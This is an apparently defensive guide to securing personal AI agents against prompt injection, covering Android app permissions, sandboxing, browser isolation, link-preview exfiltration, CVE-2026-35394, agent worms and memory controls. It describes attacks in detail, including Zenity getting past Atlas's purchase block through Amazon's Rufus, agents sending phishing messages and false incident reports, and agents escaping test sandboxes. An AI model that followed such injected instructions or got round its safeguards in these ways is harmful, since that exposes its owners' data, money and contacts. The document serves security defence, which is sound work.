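According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution*, privacy settings can use this field to show the user why an interaction happened. Android's documentation doesn't mention enforcement. The permission, the approved list, the access record and the function's enabled state decide whether a call runs, and none of them depends on the field. The e Foundation, which develops a version of Android, keeps a copy of Android's source in which the logging code has a value for "unspecified". This suggests that calls without a stated reason also go ahead.

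Enforcing the field would help with scheduled runs, because Android could block them from buying anything. It would do much less against the parcel message, because the agent fills in the field itself and the owner did ask for new messages. "User query" would therefore be an accurate label for that run, even though the stranger's text contained an instruction to unlock the door.

The access history is more useful after an attack. For each call, it records the agent, the app, the time, the duration, the type of interaction and any link to the original request. The columns AOSP Books describes don't include the function called or its arguments. From this record alone, an owner could learn that the assistant used the mail app at three in the morning, but not whether it sent anything.

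### Per-app control over Gemini

Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* (2026) promises similar controls over how Gemini automates apps. Google says Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to, can access only the apps the user allows, and should ask before making a purchase. But Google planned to add the setting for turning on automation in specific apps "later this year", along with a record of which assistants had used which apps in the previous 24 hours.

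Part of this had appeared in a test version of Android by the end of August. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a new "Agents" page meant to list agents that can read information or act in apps. The page was still empty on the phone Android Authority used.

Choosing which apps the agent may use reduces the damage an injection can do. If the owner leaves the bank's app off the list, no route can reach it, at least through automation. But the apps on the list stay open to every route. If the owner allows both WhatsApp and the smart-home app, a per-app setting doesn't distinguish the owner's request to open the door from a WhatsApp message that asks for the same thing.

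### The EU decision on access for other assistants

Owners in the European Union may soon have to set these permissions for several assistants. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services, free of charge, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the features include AppFunctions, screen automation, device settings and data that apps store on the phone. Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The decision is binding but can be challenged in court.

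The Commission's case is about competition. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, and many of the features that let an assistant act in other apps are available almost only to Gemini. Other companies can't offer a serious alternative if their assistants can't book a taxi or send a message. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the April draft "substantive and well-targeted". The Commission also says users could choose an assistant with better privacy and security.

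Google reserves AppFunctions for trusted, privileged apps, which is the basis for the security objection to opening it to more companies. Opening it gives strangers more models to attack, and some of the companies may be careless. The apps to be opened also include Google's own, such as Gmail, Messages and Phone.

The decision partly accepts this concern. For five features, including AppFunctions and screen automation, Google may limit access to services that meet objective privacy, security and integrity standards. Independent third parties will help certify these services. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May, with a decision on each within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement, arguing that it returns discretion to Google that the draft had taken away.

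Certification can exclude a careless company, but it won't make a model resist prompt injection. Google wrote Android and Gemini, and Gemini still followed instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. The terms would be more useful if they required every assistant, including Gemini, to lose its riskier tools after reading a stranger's text. The decision also forbids unnecessary friction for rival assistants, so Google could probably defend a strict consent screen most easily if Gemini had to show it too.

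### Permissions for the parcel-message assistant

The table below sets permissions for the assistant in the running example. Each row applies from when the assistant first reads text from that route until the conversation ends. If it reads from two routes, the stricter entry in each column applies. A "named contact" is someone the owner named in the typed request, before the assistant read anything else. Saved memory has no row because each saved item keeps the limits of the route it came from.

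| Text the assistant has read | Mail, calendar and files | Open web pages | Send a message | Buy something | Heating and front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's typed request | Yes | Yes | To a named contact | After approval | Heating yes; door after approval |
| Web page | No: the next web address could carry the data out | Yes, without the owner's logins | To a named contact | After approval, at a shop the owner named | No: browsing doesn't need them |
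| Link with a prompt | No: the link could start a search of the mailbox | Yes, without the owner's logins | No: the link's author may have chosen the recipient | No: the link's author may have chosen the goods | No: anyone could have written the link |
| Shared or pasted text | No: the task needs only the shared text | No: the text may be private | To a named contact | No: the text could change the order | No: hidden text could ask for them |
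| WhatsApp notification | No: reading out messages doesn't need them | No: a web address could carry messages out | To a named contact | No: anyone with the number could place an order | No: the sender may be outside the door |
| Other notifications | No: reading them out doesn't need other data | No: a web address could carry a login code out | No: a message could carry a login code out | No: any installed app could place an order | No: any installed app can post a notification |
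| Email | Yes | No: a web address could carry mail out | To a named contact | No: a false invoice could start a payment | No: handling mail doesn't need them |
| Calendar invitation | Yes | No: a web address could carry appointments out | To a named contact | No: an invitation could choose the seller | No: invitation titles have opened windows through Gemini |
| Shared document | Yes | No: a web address could carry files out | To a named contact | No: the document could change the order | No: reading files doesn't need them |

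When the owner asks for new messages, the parcel message can no longer make the agent open the door, order anything or write to the owner's contacts. The agent could still include a false delivery notice in the summary, with a phone number for the owner to call.

The owner loses some convenience too. If Ana writes on WhatsApp that 20 degrees would be nice for her visit, the assistant can't set the heating after reading her message. The owner has to start a new conversation and type the temperature. An owner who finds this too inconvenient could allow heating changes within a few degrees on the WhatsApp row and leave the lock as it is.

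## Isolating the agent's code, browser sessions and screen

Some permissions are broader than they look. Permission to open web pages can cover every site where the owner is logged in. A tool that runs shell commands is broader still, because one command can read a folder of tax returns and the next can upload it. An owner who needs such a tool can run it in a sandbox.

### Four ways to confine code

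A program opens files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A hostile program that exploits a bug in the kernel can take over the whole computer, so a sandbox's security depends heavily on which kernel the agent's code can reach.

| Method | What it shares with the host | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel and the installed programs | Access to files and network addresses outside a list of rules | Very little time, but somebody has to write good rules |
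| Container | The kernel | Access to the host's files and processes, except those the owner mounts | Building an image of the software, and some start-up time |
| WebAssembly runtime | The process that runs it, and the kernel behind that | Any action for which the host has not supplied a function | Many existing programs won't run in it |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the program that manages the machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Memory for a second kernel, and awkward access to graphics processors |

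*Restricted processes* start fastest. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux tool of this kind and sets a target of starting in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Setting up a container seems excessive for Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds.

*Containers* give a program its own view of the files and processes, but all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. gVisor reduces this risk by handling the container's requests in a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes sequential file reads take about 20 to 40% longer. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so a person waiting for an answer would hardly notice the added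 delay. A developer compiling software might notice it, and some build tools depend on details of the real kernel that gVisor doesn't reproduce.

*WebAssembly* is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program gets a block of memory and can call only the functions that the host gives it, so it can't open files unless the host provides a function for that. This suits a small job such as converting a spreadsheet, but not an agent that needs a normal command line.

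*MicroVMs* are small virtual machines that each run their own stripped-down kernel. Hostile code has to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that manages the machine, before it can attack the host. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon uses microVMs to run customers' code in its cloud. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers, but says that how they compare with Seatbelt, the rule-based sandbox in macOS, depends on the threat.

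AI agents broke out of test sandboxes in 2026, so a more capable model needs a stronger sandbox. A microVM seems sensible for an agent that reads strangers' text and can run any command. A restricted process is probably enough for a fixed script that the owner wrote.

### A tight container, line by line

Many owners will use a container anyway, because their software supports it. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, uses containers only for jobs that need a graphics processor and virtual machines for everything else. The table below combines most of the paper's container settings with a closed network and a scratch folder. It uses the setting names from Docker, a common program for running containers.

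| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--read-only` | The code can't replace the container's system programs or hide changes among them. |
| `--tmpfs /workspace` | The code gets a scratch folder in memory, which disappears when the container stops. |
| `--network=none` | The code can't upload anything or contact other devices in the home. |
| `--user=1001` | The code runs as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator account. |
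| `--cap-drop=ALL` | The code loses special powers that Linux grants separately, such as changing network settings. |
| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | The code can't gain rights by starting a program that has more of them. |
| `--pids-limit=200` | A runaway program can't fill the machine with processes. Memory and processor limits do a similar job. |
| One project folder, mounted read-only | The code can read the files for this task and none of the owner's others. |

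The owner should not mount anything that contains secrets, such as the home folder, saved browser data or keys for logging in to other computers. Mounting Docker's control socket is just as dangerous, because a program that can reach it can start a new container with full access to the host. Many programs receive access tokens through environment variables, so the owner should check those too.

Some tasks need a credential. *Tracekit Box* puts only a placeholder inside the virtual machine. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real credential in one header of requests to named servers, and removes the credential from any reply. The agent can use the account without being able to copy the credential, but it can still misuse the account while the task is running.

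The owner also has to get the agent's results out of the sandbox. If the project folder were writable from inside the sandbox, hostile code could change a script that the owner later runs outside it. *Steerability via constraints* therefore has the agent work on a copy, with no way to write to the original. *Sandlock* aims to let the owner preview file changes before keeping or discarding them.

A closed network stops the agent inside the container from downloading software or calling a remote model. *Steerability via constraints* instead sends traffic through a gate, which is more useful but could let stolen data out.

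OpenClaw's sandbox is opt-in. While it is off, shell commands run directly on the computer that hosts the gateway and can read whatever the gateway's user account can read. The sandbox also has to be protected from attackers who try to turn it off, because in the attack that stole a gateway token through a crafted link, the token was enough to change the sandbox settings. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four agents they examined. The code that controls access to files has the same privileges as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over the input code may be able to bypass the file controls. A boundary enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine doesn't have this problem.

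### SideKernel and the people who don't use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried. Most of those 35 said they had never considered it. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional and university circles, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxing is probably less common among coding agent users in general.

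The people who had used one complained mainly about setting everything up again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. SideKernel tries to fix these problems while treating the agent as hostile, whatever the cause. One short command starts a fresh virtual machine with the current folder inside it. The agent has to request any other file, and the owner approves the request outside the virtual machine. The login for Claude, the only agent SideKernel supports so far, stays on the Mac, where a proxy adds it to requests. A switch can cut all outside traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model, and restoring the traffic needs the owner's approval.

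Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products in 23 pass-or-fail tests.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A pass means the product has a built-in way to do something, such as pasting an image into the sandbox. The tests didn't measure speed, and nobody tried to break out of the sandboxes. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review either, so the claim that it is secure is based on its design. Prasakis developed one of the five products and wrote the tests, though the pass criteria were fixed beforehand.

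Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel are tied at 19, but they differ in a way that matters for security. Docker Sandboxes can block internet access except to chosen sites and can list the sites an agent has contacted, while SideKernel can do neither.

Prasakis openly accepts some risk for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, and any network port it opens becomes available on the Mac, which could expose a hostile service there. Prasakis lists no risk for the `save` command, which keeps installed programs for later sandboxes. But the command runs inside the virtual machine, so hostile code might be able to use it to survive after that machine is gone.

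### The same-origin policy

A virtual machine protects the owner's files, but an agent can still do a lot of harm through a browser logged in to the owner's accounts. Browsers have their own barrier, called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, domain and port, so a bank and a shop have different origins. When the owner logs in to the bank, its server gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with later requests to identify the owner. The policy prevents code on the shop's page from reading the bank's page or cookies, even when both pages are open.

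An agent that works across tabs isn't part of any one page, so it can read text on one site and type it into another, as its owner could. The policy has no rule against that.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. In their attack, a hostile page contains a frame that displays a page from another site, where the user is logged in. When the user asks for a summary, instructions on the hostile page make the agent include the framed page in the summary and enter the summary in a form that sends it to the attacker.

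The attack worked on OpenAI's Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for the attack to work if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and correspondingly fewer features. The attack requires the other site to allow framing and to accept cookies inside the frame, which many sensitive sites don't. Still, in the more permissive browsers, the separation between sites now depends on the agent resisting prompt injection.

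OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had sent OpenAI two full end-to-end injections in January 2026.

### Zenity's attacks on Atlas

Zenity presented its research at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. According to The Indian Express, the research covers more than 20 flaws in browsers and browser extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

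Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the best protected of the browsers it tested. Atlas's agent couldn't reach the computer's files or connect to programs running on it, but the attack required neither. The attackers planted a comment under a post on X and waited for a user to ask Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent the agent to a page that presented extra steps as part of signing up. The agent followed them, opening WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and sending a phishing message to every contact.

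Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, but the user had to ask for something involving that thread, so it is closer to what Nassi and colleagues call "1/2-click".

Atlas checked for hostile pages, injected instructions and unexpected visits to sensitive sites, and its system prompt told it to confirm before sending a message. All four safeguards depended on a model's judgement. Zenity got past some by disguising its instructions and others by making the attack look like part of the user's request.

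The second attack began the same way but went to Amazon. Atlas filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, then stopped at the final purchase button. Zenity spent a couple of days trying to get it to press the button, but ordinary code blocked the click. So Zenity had Atlas send a request to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed the order.

OpenAI's rule worked as written, but it covered only a button, and Amazon offered another way to buy. OpenAI can't keep track of every assistant that shops add to their sites. An owner who wants to rule out purchases needs to keep the agent out of the shop account or remove the account's saved card.

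OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in February. In August it said it had "deployed an update to address the issue" earlier in the year and that the protections extend to browsing in the new ChatGPT app. Zenity Labs says there is no patch, because such a browser is meant to read pages and act on them. Both could be right, since an update may stop these particular attacks but leave the agent's access unchanged. OpenAI had already scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August.

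The other products had different weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes an email that led Claude's Chrome extension to share every file in a user's Google Drive with the attacker. Anthropic classified Zenity's reports as "informative". In the talk *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) says that the agents in Gemini and Edge can connect to programs on the user's computer. That should worry anyone who runs an OpenClaw gateway on the same computer and relies on outsiders being unable to reach it.

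Zenity's demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

### Keeping the agent away from logged-in sites

A separate browser profile is the easiest remedy. Each profile has its own cookies, so an agent in a new one starts logged out everywhere, and the owner can log in only where the agent needs an account. If the agent in Zenity's first attack had used a profile never linked to WhatsApp Web, it would have reached a login screen instead of a contact list. The profile should also have no saved passwords and no password-manager extension. On a phone, where browsers often lack profiles, a second browser app used only by the agent provides much the same separation.

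A separate browser profile doesn't isolate the sites within it from one another. If the agent is logged in to both a mailbox and a shop, instructions in an email can still lead it to buy something. Using one profile for each sensitive account is safer.

An agent can compare prices or read the news without logging in, but it needs a login to reorder last week's groceries. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by Futurism, Atlas's agent "won't be logged into any of your online accounts without your specific approval". Keeping the agent logged out protects each account only until the owner approves a login to it.

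For tasks that do need logins, the browser can limit which sites the agent uses. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, which keeps two lists of origins for each task. Gemini may only read from origins on the first list, but it may also click and type on those on the second. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model. When Gemini tries to visit a new site, a separate checker that never sees the contents of web pages decides whether the site is relevant to the task.

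In the newsletter example, X and the newsletter's site would be on the lists, but WhatsApp Web would not. The planted comment might still make Gemini propose a visit to WhatsApp, but the checker would compare that proposal with the newsletter request and should refuse it. The checker is also a model, so it can make mistakes, though the attacker has no direct way to write to it. The lists can't help if the task involves WhatsApp. They also treat X as a single site, so a stranger's comment reaches Gemini along with the post above it.

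Chrome's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act. A couple of months after Google announced it, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini still met the preconditions for their attack, so frame filtering was apparently incomplete or not yet in place. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, so more browsers may adopt similar limits.

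### A separate display on the phone

Android runs each app under its own user account, so one app can't normally open another's private files. An assistant that reads the screen and taps on it gets around this separation, much as a browser agent gets around the same-origin policy. Computer Control is Android's attempt to confine such an assistant. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, it works like this:

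1. The assistant requests a session and names up to six apps. Only an assistant that the manufacturer preinstalled can do this, and Android allows one active session at a time.
2. Android asks the owner for permission to automate those apps.
3. If the owner agrees, Android starts the app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, in the background.
4. The assistant takes screenshots of the virtual display and sends taps, swipes and typed text back to it.
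5. The assistant can hand control to the owner, for example to confirm a payment, and the owner can also take over.

Android has supported virtual displays since Android 13 in 2022, according to Android Authority. Gemini's automation uses a similar virtual window, and heise online's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic* reports that Gemini can reach only specific apps from it, not the whole device.

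The assistant works on a separate display, so the owner can keep using the phone. If the owner has approved only a taxi app for a session, an injected instruction can't make the assistant open the bank's app. But approved apps run with their existing data, so the assistant is normally logged in to them as the owner.

Android Enterprise says that agents in an Android phone's personal profile can't access or automate apps in its work profile, a separate area that an employer manages. It also says that administrators can disable AI automation on managed devices altogether.

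### Hostile text on the screen

In July 2026, *(A)I Sees What You Don't* described seven attacks on third-party agents that operate Android phones. Some exploit how the agents read the screen, since an agent may pick up text that is invisible or barely noticeable to a person and treat it as an instruction.

Other attacks exploit how the agents act. Android gives outside agents no dedicated way to operate apps, so many use channels meant for other purposes, such as the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool for controlling a phone from a computer. Attackers can misuse those channels too, and some attacks inject commands from one device into another.

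Computer Control should help with the second problem because it gives the assistant a channel with its own permission. It doesn't help with the first, because the assistant still works from screenshots.

An attacker also doesn't need to get a malicious app onto the phone. Promptfoo's *Mobile Agent Channel Subversion* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of model vulnerabilities, summarises an October 2025 paper in which adverts, notifications and embedded web pages took over phone agents. Some agents abandoned the task to tap on an advert, and some clicked through Android's warnings about harmful files and installed the software. Many of the tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and Promptfoo knows of no independent reproduction. A virtual display may keep other apps' notifications out of the screenshots, but adverts inside an approved app will still appear in them.

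A more drastic remedy is for the agent to stop using the screen. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026) proposes Aura, an operating-system design that replaces screen-reading, and reports that Aura cut the success rate of attacks on high-risk tasks from about 40% to 4.4%. AppFunctions also avoids the screen, but its results can still contain text written by strangers.

### Misuse of an allowed tool

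Suppose the owner asks the parcel-message assistant to answer Ana on WhatsApp. Any code the assistant writes runs in a microVM, its browser is logged out, and it can open only WhatsApp on its virtual display. The parcel message is also in the chat list. The assistant could still follow the stranger's instruction and write to the owner's other contacts, because that takes the same app, account and send button as replying to Ana.

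None of the sandboxes would stop this misuse of a permitted tool. Blocking the extra messages requires checking each recipient before the message goes out.

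## Controlling outgoing messages, links and saved memory

The parcel message can cause lasting harm only if the agent sends something out, operates a device or saves text that it will read again later. Permissions and sandboxes block some of these actions completely, but an assistant that can't reply, open a page or remember anything is not much use. For the actions that remain allowed, ordinary code has to check what the model has written before the runtime acts on it.

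### Link previews

A reply to the owner seems like the safest thing an agent can send, and the permissions for the parcel-message assistant don't restrict it at all. But many messaging apps show a preview of any link in a message, and to make one they have to request the linked page. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, a 2026 disclosure by a security company, describes how an attacker can use that request to steal data:

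1. Text on a web page or in an email makes the model include a link in its reply. The link leads to the attacker's server, and the model adds private data to the end of the address as a query parameter.
2. The agent sends the reply to its owner, for example on Telegram.
3. Telegram finds the link and requests the page to get a title and a picture for the preview.
4. The request contains the whole address, so the private data appears in the attacker's server log.

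If the messaging app previews the link, the data in it leaks before the owner has read the reply, rather than only if they tap the link. Blocking network access inside the agent's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the messaging app makes the request.

PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's default Telegram configuration could leak data through link previews. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord among the other apps with link previews. PromptArmor also ran a public site where people could test combinations of agent and app, and one log contains a name and an API key (a password for programs) that arrived through a preview. Volunteers chose what to test and reported which agent they had used, so the results can't be used to rank products by safety.

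Willison (2024) passed on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger about this risk in Slack and Discord chatbots two years before PromptArmor called it "largely unrecognized".

Both sources give a setting that turns previews off. For OpenClaw on Telegram, the owner adds `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of the configuration file. A program that posts to Slack can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false with each message. Each of these settings applies to only one channel, so an owner who connects a second app has to check its preview settings too. PromptArmor also wants messaging apps to let people turn previews off for a single chat.

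An attacker can still hope that the owner taps a link containing private data. The runtime can reduce this risk by allowing only links that appear, character for character, in something the agent read or the owner typed. An attacker who wrote the address in advance couldn't have put the owner's data in it. One bit could still leak, rather than a whole mailbox, if a hostile page included two links and instructions for the model to choose one if the owner is away and the other if not.

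### Checking an address before the agent opens it

Suppose the owner asks when the parcel will arrive, and the model proposes to open a tracking link. Opening it sends the full address to whoever runs the site, so the checks have to come first:

1. **Scheme.** This is the part before the colon, such as https. The code should accept https, perhaps http, and nothing else. A list of forbidden schemes is weaker because any installed app can add a new one.
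2. **Site.** The code compares the complete domain with those the task needs. Comparing only the beginning would let through a stranger's domain that starts with the courier's name.
3. **Parameters.** A tracking number is what one would expect here, while a long value that the model wrote itself could contain an email. An attacker can also put data in the path or in the first part of the domain, so it is safer to apply the character-for-character rule to the whole address.
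4. **Redirects.** A server can answer a request by sending the browser to another address. The code should stop at every redirect and repeat the first three checks before it makes the next request.

Some well-known sites redirect visitors to any address given in a link's parameter. If the agent checks only the first address, such a link passes and the browser ends up on the attacker's page. Checking the final page after it loads is too late, because every server along the way has already received the URL requested from it, including any data in that URL.

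MōBrowser is a toolkit for building apps that display web pages. According to its developer, TeamDev, by default it cancels navigation, including redirects, to any origin outside a trusted list before the document loads. This rule applies only to the main page, so pictures and frames from other servers need a separate rule.

### CVE-2026-35394: from a web address to a phone call

On a phone, an unchecked address can do more than open a page. Mobile Next's mobile-mcp is a server that lets AI agents control a connected phone through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its `mobile_open_url` tool is supposed to open a web address.

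According to GitHub's *GHSA-5QHV-X9J4-C3VM* (2026), the tool passed any address the model supplied to Android through the Android Debug Bridge, as a VIEW intent. It did not check the scheme, so tel: addresses opened in the phone app and sms: addresses in the messaging app. A hostile web page or document could therefore instruct the agent to open an address that wasn't a web page.

The security advisory lists what an attacker could do this way:

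- run USSD codes, the short codes that people dial to reach hidden functions of a phone or network
- call premium-rate numbers
- draft text messages with any content
- reach the stores through which Android apps share contacts, text messages and call logs
- open prompts to install an app

The published demonstrations are milder than the list. One displayed a Pixel 7a's serial number, and another opened the messaging app with a message already filled in. An agent that can also tap the screen might send that message. GitHub warns that USSD codes behave differently on different devices, and that a code might start a factory reset on some of them.

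GitHub published the advisory on 4 April 2026 and rated the flaw high severity. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35394* (2026) records that proof-of-concept code exists and that attackers can't easily automate the attack. NIST's *CVE-2026-35394 Detail* (2026) classifies it as a failure to check authorisation when handling custom schemes, a kind of bug that is much older than language models.

Version 0.0.50 fixed the flaw by accepting only http and https URLs unless the user sets `MOBILEMCP_ALLOW_UNSAFE_URLS=1`. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-35394* notes that this setting brings the vulnerability back, and that users of older versions have to disable the tool or check URLs before passing them to it. Assessing an installation therefore means checking the setting as well as the version number.

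The fix covers only the scheme, so an https address still needs the other checks.

### Replies belong in the conversation that asked for them

When the owner asks on Telegram for new messages, the agent should answer in that chat. The runtime can set the destination to the chat the request came from and let the model write only the text. An injected instruction can then still corrupt the answer, but it can't send it to someone else. The only other recipients should be contacts the owner named in the request.

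This rule is weaker in groups. If the stranger is in the group where the owner asks a question, a reply there delivers the owner's data to the stranger. The runtime therefore also has to check that every group member may read the data, as the label rules require.

OpenClaw doesn't confine messages in this way. It warns that an agent with the message tool can by default send to other conversations and through other apps, so a request that arrives on WhatsApp can lead to a message on Slack. This seems to be a change. According to a docs page from when the project was called Clawdbot, it blocked messages between apps unless users allowed them. The same page described an optional marker that shows the recipient which app a message came from.

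Owners can restore a limit for all agents or for one. In a May beta version, OpenClaw (2026) added a setting for single agents, `tools.message.crossContext`, which can keep a public agent's messages in the current conversation. An owner who denies only the `group:messaging` tool group still leaves two sending tools available, `conversations_send` and `sessions_send`. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the messaging group contains only the message tool, and these two belong to the sessions group.

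An agent can also reveal data through its ordinary chat replies. The commands `/reasoning`, `/verbose` and `/trace` add details of the agent's work to its replies, which can include tool arguments, web addresses and data the model has seen. OpenClaw recommends keeping them off in public rooms. It also removes stray internal markup from outgoing replies, but this won't catch a reply that contains a stolen email.

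False messages can be as harmful as leaked ones. In Promptfoo's *OpenClaw at Work*, testers sent a local OpenClaw agent to a malicious page. The agent listed its own capabilities, gathered secrets into new files and sent false incident reports. This was a single chain of events in a deliberately permissive set-up, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen. The reports went only to test receivers on the same computer, but a colleague who received one from the owner's account would have had little reason to doubt it.

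### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Text can spread in a similar way if an agent saves it, reads it again later and passes it on. Zha and Wang (2026) tested this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* on three open-source agent frameworks connected to Slack and Telegram. They call the frameworks A, B and C because they had reported the problem to the maintainers and were waiting for fixes.

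The attacker needs no access to anyone's computer, only the ability to post in a channel that an agent reads. Many agents wake up at regular intervals, a feature known as a heartbeat, and consult a file of pending tasks. The attack uses that file:

1. The attacker posts a message, and the first agent reads it.
2. The agent writes the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, into its task file.
3. At the next heartbeat, the runtime loads the file into the model's context. The attacker may be long gone by then.
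4. The model follows the instruction and posts a message containing it to a shared channel.
5. A second agent reads the message and does the same.

In all three frameworks, the instruction infected a chain of three agents without any human action after the first message. It also passed between agents built on different frameworks. In one test, an infected agent with few permissions posted a message that led a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's actions with its own tools. In another, an agent sent out its system prompt and the files in its workspace. How fast the instruction spreads depends mainly on the heartbeat, so agents that wake every few minutes could infect one another within minutes.

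Zha and Wang found 31 files or other stores from which saved text could get back into a model's context. The runtime loads 26 of them into the user's prompt and five into the system prompt. The models obeyed text in the user's prompt more often, though Zha and Wang report the difference only as "high" against "lower", without figures. They suggest this happens because developers train models to act on what the user asks, and because this text comes last, just before the answer.

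An instruction may still work after agents summarise and rephrase it in their messages to each other. Zha and Wang used one model to write candidate instructions, a second to summarise them and a third to judge what was left. Candidates improved this way kept more of their effect, though again there are no figures.

The evidence about models is weaker. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied 100% of the time, so Zha and Wang conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how agents are built. But both models are small and older, and Zha and Wang don't say how many runs they made. The result shows that the route exists, but it provides little evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would follow the instruction at each step, and several steps must succeed in a chain of three agents.

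On Framework A, removing one permission only partly stopped the attack. An agent that couldn't send messages still became permanently infected, and one that couldn't write files still passed the instruction on. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from doing its ordinary work.

According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, an owner with several agents can at least give each one a list of the agents it may send requests to. Unlike an empty global list, an empty list here blocks requests to all agents. The list limits only what an agent sends, so to protect the agent that controls the door, the owner has to edit the lists of all the others. Under some settings, sub-agents that an agent has started stay reachable even when the owner turns off messages between agents.

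### Stopping saved text from coming back

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, relies on the order of events. Writing a hostile instruction to a file does no harm by itself. The danger comes when the agent reads it back while it can still do damage. If f is a file, the system must never allow this sequence:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

W is a write that outside text may have influenced, R is a read that gives a model the file's contents, and A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a command or saving to memory. Running a program that only checks the file's format and returns "valid" or "invalid" doesn't count as R, because the text never reaches the model.

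The runtime breaks the sequence in four places:

- It refuses to load a marked file into the model's context while the agent has high-risk tools.
- It seals the files that define the agent's identity and rules, so the agent can't change them while running.
- It keeps new memories out of the context until they pass a fixed set of tests.
- After the model has read outside text, it blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. The tools come back only with a fresh context or after a check outside the model.

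Zha and Wang prove that no instruction can complete the sequence under these rules. The rules forbid each step almost directly, so the proof is short and depends mainly on its assumptions. The runtime has to see every read and every risky action, and the marks have to stay with each file across restarts. An agent with an unrestricted shell can read files without the runtime noticing, so Zha and Wang say such systems would need extra enforcement by the operating system or a container. The proof also assumes that the runtime refuses risky actions after an outside read. If it asks a person instead, that person can approve the step that completes the sequence.

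In tests on Framework A, the defence blocked every attack demonstrated in the paper. The paper reports no disruption to legitimate work, but it gives no completion rates and leaves measurements of delay to later work. Label checks made CaMeL and FIDES fail a large share of ordinary tasks, so this claim needs completion rates to support it before an owner relies on it.

### Who may write to memory

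Saved memory is the most convenient place for an attacker to insert text, because the runtime loads it into every conversation. Companies already use links with prewritten prompts to add recommendations to it. A simple safeguard is to let the model propose entries and have ordinary code decide which to keep.

Zha and Wang divide memory into two stores. Summaries, tool results and the model's own notes go into a candidate store that the runtime never loads automatically. An entry c moves to trusted memory only if it passes five tests:

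Promote(c) = Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ (Auth(c) ≤ A_max) ∧ (TTL(c) ≤ T_max)

The runtime saves an entry only if it passes every test. To fit the schema, the entry must have a predefined form, such as a date or a preferred temperature. The runtime rejects instructions for the future, commands and permission changes because they fit no such form. The source must be allowed to write this kind of entry, and the scope limits which users and tasks the entry applies to. Auth is how much authority the entry would have, and TTL ("time to live") is how long it lasts.

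For the parcel-message assistant, the entries could look like this:

| Proposed entry | Source the runtime records | What the assistant may use it for | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred temperature: 20 degrees | Owner, typed request | Setting the heating | After a year, unless the owner renews it |
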